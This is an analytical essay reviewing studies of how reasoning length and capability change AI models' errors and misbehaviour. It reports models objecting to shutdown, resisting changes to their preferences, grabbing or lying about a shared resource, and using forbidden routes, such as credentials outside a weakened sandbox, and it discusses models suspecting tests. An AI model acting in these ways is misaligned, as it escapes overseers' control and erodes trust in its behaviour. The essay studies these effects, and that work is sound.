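One task asked how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, but added irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with long reasoning. With five distractions and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek's R1 was right in 70 per cent of its shortest answers and 30 per cent of its longest. But when the distractions were computer code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate as it was asked to reason for longer. On logic puzzles, the accuracy of Opus 4 rose with moderate reasoning, fell with more,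 and then recovered as reasoning grew longer still.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this. Extra reasoning does less harm when the model has evidence to check its ideas against, much as a better-trained proxy supported more selection.

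Gema and colleagues also tested attitudes relevant to safety, including whether the model objected to being turned off. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice answers that expressed no objection.

| Model | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 47 |
| OpenAI o3 | 72 | 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 71 | about 72 |

Of the three models, Sonnet 4 shows a fall, another shows a weak rise and the third shows almost no change. Gema and colleagues chose this set of questions for close study because its trends were clear. Most of the other safety questions gave flat or noisy results, so the fall for Sonnet 4 is not evidence of a general tendency.

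Longer reasoning could cause such a fall without changing what the model prefers. Suppose a model gives the accepting answer every time on 45 per cent of the questions and 27 per cent of the time on the rest, for an average of about 60 per cent. Under the softmax rule, as the model chooses more precisely, the first rate stays at 100 per cent and the second falls towards zero, so the average falls towards 45 per cent.

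Sonnet 4's written reasoning suggests that more than precision changed. Without extended reasoning, the model usually denied having any sense of self-preservation. With the longest reasoning, it often said it was reluctant to stop interacting with people, but questioned whether that reluctance was real. The test recorded only the model's answers to questions, not whether it would resist a real shutdown.

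Training can change the effect of longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. A version that also penalised needless reasoning reached 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens, or word fragments. The same way of adding capability may therefore improve one model's results and worsen another's.

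### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more random

An agent that makes consistent errors may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that makes random errors may have no stable goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split its average error as

error = bias² + variance,

where bias measures how far its typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. They call the share of error that comes from variance its incoherence. If a model always picks the same wrong answer, its incoherence is 0. If its errors cancel out on average, its incoherence is 1.

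Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, two smaller OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on the questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different answers to the same question. On science questions, errors were more random when a model reasoned for longer than usual, but accuracy was about the same. Software repairs that took more steps showed the same pattern.

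This comparison keeps the model and the question fixed, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning made the errors random. A model that starts out confused may both reason for longer and give an erratic answer. When Hägele and colleagues instead raised the reasoning budget on the science questions, accuracy improved, and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. This is nearly the opposite of what comparing a model's long and short answers suggests. Only the budget experiment changes capability in the sense used by comparative statics.

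Averaging the answer probabilities from E attempts reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. But an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts.

### Larger and more able models

Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Incoherence therefore does not consistently rise or fall with model size.

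Incoherence can rise even as a model's answers become less random. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so a quarter of its error is random. If a larger model reduces both to 0.05, its answers vary less, but half of its remaining error is random. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern in small models they trained to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned what to aim for sooner than how to reach it over many steps.

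Random errors are more likely to accumulate over longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues expect that capable systems working on difficult tasks will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal.

In these tests, however, the right answer was known and the training objective had no serious flaw. Hägele and colleagues point out that the consistent error caused by a wrong objective doesn't shrink as the model gets better at meeting that objective, so it would come to make up most of the model's error. Their results are therefore compatible with the sharp drops in true reward that Pan and colleagues found.

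In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used the models' choices to estimate the utility each model assigned to each outcome, and measured ability by accuracy on MMLU.

As models became more capable, a single utility function described their choices better. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These trends make it more reasonable to treat capable models as agents that choose the option with the highest utility.

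More capable models also behaved more as if they valued means for the sake of ends. In each of 20 scenarios, two starting situations could lead to a good or bad outcome with given probabilities. More capable models' ratings of the starting situations more closely matched the outcomes those situations were likely to produce. The pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. Instrumental convergence requires models to value means in this way, but this result does not show which means a model will pursue.

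In one study, researchers labelled each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and whether that power was coercive, meaning that it relied on physical force. More capable models generally disliked coercive power more, although there were exceptions. Models moderately liked non-coercive power, with no trend as capability increased. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, particularly large ones.

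Some of these trends may be a by-product of models answering more consistently. Suppose the true correlation between a model's preferences and coercive power is −0.6, but half of the variation in its estimated utilities is noise. The measured correlation is then about −0.42, and it moves towards −0.6 as the noise disappears, even if the preferences stay the same. The same effect could make models' opposition to having their preferences changed seem to grow.

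More capable models also had more similar estimated utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest may come from overlapping training data. If utilities change with capability, a trend across the 23 models combines the effect of greater capability with the effect of different goals. The data also come mostly from stated preferences, and a model whose stated preferences oppose coercive power may still use it when a task gives it the opportunity.

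### More power over a shared resource

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests language models in a game where four copies of one model share a pool of 120 dollars. In each of up to 12 rounds, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. The remaining pool then doubles, up to a limit of 120 dollars, but if it falls below 12 dollars it is lost.

The experiment had four versions. In the first, all agents acted at once and each could take up to 30. In the second, one agent was a "boss", who had the same limit but acted last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" acted last and could take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king also announced the size of the pool beforehand and could lie about it. Borah adapted the first three versions from an experiment with human volunteers, and ran every version five times with each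 of 11 models. Borah's instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation.

The pool became less likely to last as the leading agent gained power. The share of runs in which it lasted all 12 rounds was on average 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. For the six models in the table, the pool lasted in 27 of 30 runs with equal agents, 14 with a boss, 7 with a king and 4 with a king who could lie. The table gives the average percentage of the remaining pool that the leading agent took in each round.

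| Model | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 29.7 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.8 | 40.0 | 87.4 |
| o3 | 17.6 | 41.9 | 20.5 |
| o4-mini | 36.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The share rose from boss to king for every model, although barely for GPT-5. Adding the power to lie raised the share for three models and lowered it for the other three. The largest fall, from 41.9 to 20.5 per cent for o3, may be due to chance, because that model's results varied widely across the five runs.

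The theory comes close to covering the change from boss to king. The leader chooses a single number, the amount to take, so removing the limit of 30 raises its option set in the strong set order. In a single round, a dollar taken is worth 1/3 to the leader and a dollar left is worth 1/4, so the leader does best by taking as much as possible, and a king takes more than a boss.

The incentive is different over 12 rounds. Suppose the other three agents take 15 each. If the king takes the remaining 75 in the first round, it earns 25 and the pool is gone. If it takes 15, it earns 5 + 15 = 20, and the remaining 60 doubles back to 120. Repeating this for 12 rounds earns the king 240, so if the pool collapses early, the king usually loses most of what it could have earned.

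So taking as much as many kings did was not the best way for an agent to maximise its own payoff, and the theorem can't explain it. The six models also had the relevant knowledge. When Borah asked them to choose between taking the most at once and a sustainable plan with a higher total payoff, they answered correctly 92 to 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet as king it emptied the pool within a round or two. In the runs where GPT-4o and o3 sustained the pool to the end, the king took little at first and a large share in the last round, when it had no future income left to protect.

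General ability did not reliably prevent collapse. The pool lasted in all five of GPT-4o's games with a king but in none of those played by GPT-5, the newer model. The smaller models also did badly. These models differ in training as well as ability, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than comparing roles within each model.

### When a task can't be done any other way

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether AI agents resist shutdown or acquire resources while doing ordinary computer work. The agents have files, tools, logs and written policies, and can pursue an instrumental goal as a means of finishing the task. They did so in 86 (5.1 per cent) of 1,680 runs, 168 for each model.

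Making the task impossible to complete without such behaviour had the clearest effect, raising its rate by 15.7 percentage points over matched tasks. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. Removing the permitted route makes the best plan without such behaviour less valuable to the agent, so the agent gains more by engaging in it. Stressing the importance of success may make plans with and without such behaviour more valuable.

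This comparison varies the task rather than the agent's capability, but it suggests why capability could have opposite effects on different tasks. Suppose an agent with skill t, between 0 and 1, first tries a permitted route, which works with probability t. If that fails, it tries a forbidden route, which also works with probability t.

| Skill t | Uses the forbidden route, if a permitted one exists | Uses the forbidden route, if no permitted one exists |
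|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 90% |

The first rate is t(1 − t), which rises until t is 0.5 and then falls, because a highly skilled agent rarely needs the forbidden route. The second is t, which keeps rising. In this example, the agent's goal and its willingness to break the rule stay the same throughout. A test with only solvable tasks could therefore show less rule-breaking even as the agent became more likely to break the rule when it had no alternative.

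### A fall in rule-breaking across releases

Anthropic has measured how often its models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine them. In a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

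Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the most capable of the three. The independent evaluator METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier model, on tasks whose results are easy to check. Pogorelec reports that in a test with 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. Although Mythos 5.2 was the best at finding vulnerabilities, it was no more likely than the other models to use anything outside the sandbox.

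The three figures fall sharply, then barely change. The difference between 3.3 and 3.1 per cent is too small to count as a trend, because even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly a percentage point. Over a wider range of capability, the rate probably rose before it fell, since a model too weak to find an outside credential can't use one. That would make the series a reversal, with Mythos 5 near the peak.

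If Mythos 5.2 could find a way out in at least as many scenarios as Mythos 5, it must have been at most a twelfth as likely to take one it found. Training may have caused this directly. The new model may also have needed outside files less often, like the skilled agent with a permitted route, or it may have recognised the test.

Outsiders can't separate the effects of training and capability. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, training data or training methods of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary in the newer model's system card (the safety report published with it), so the summary doesn't explain the fall. Anthropic also trains its product lines differently. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's weaker cyberattack skills partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant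 training. Opus 5.5 and the Mythos models may therefore not form a single scale of capability.

Pogorelec adds that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If the model still broke out in 39 per cent of the scenarios it took to be real, and never in those it took to be tests, it would have to suspect a test in about 92 per cent of scenarios to explain the whole fall. But Opus 5.5 had nearly the same low breakout rate and voiced suspicion less often. This counts against test recognition as the main cause, unless Opus 5.5 often suspected a test without saying so.

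Other measures of the same models changed differently. In Anthropic's automated assessment of deception, cooperation with misuse and similar behaviour, Mythos 5 had a low overall rate, close to that of the earlier Opus 4.8, even though it often left the weakened sandbox. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the release between Mythos 5 and 5.2, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files elsewhere. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models, which are more capable. Whether misbehaviour appears to rise, fall or show no trend depends on which measure and which pair of models are chosen.

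Anthropic could narrow down the causes by testing only Mythos 5.2. Running the sandbox test at several reasoning budgets would vary the model's capability without changing its training. Including tasks that the model can't finish inside the sandbox would show whether it leaves more often when it has no permitted way to finish, and whether longer reasoning makes it more or less likely to leave in those cases.
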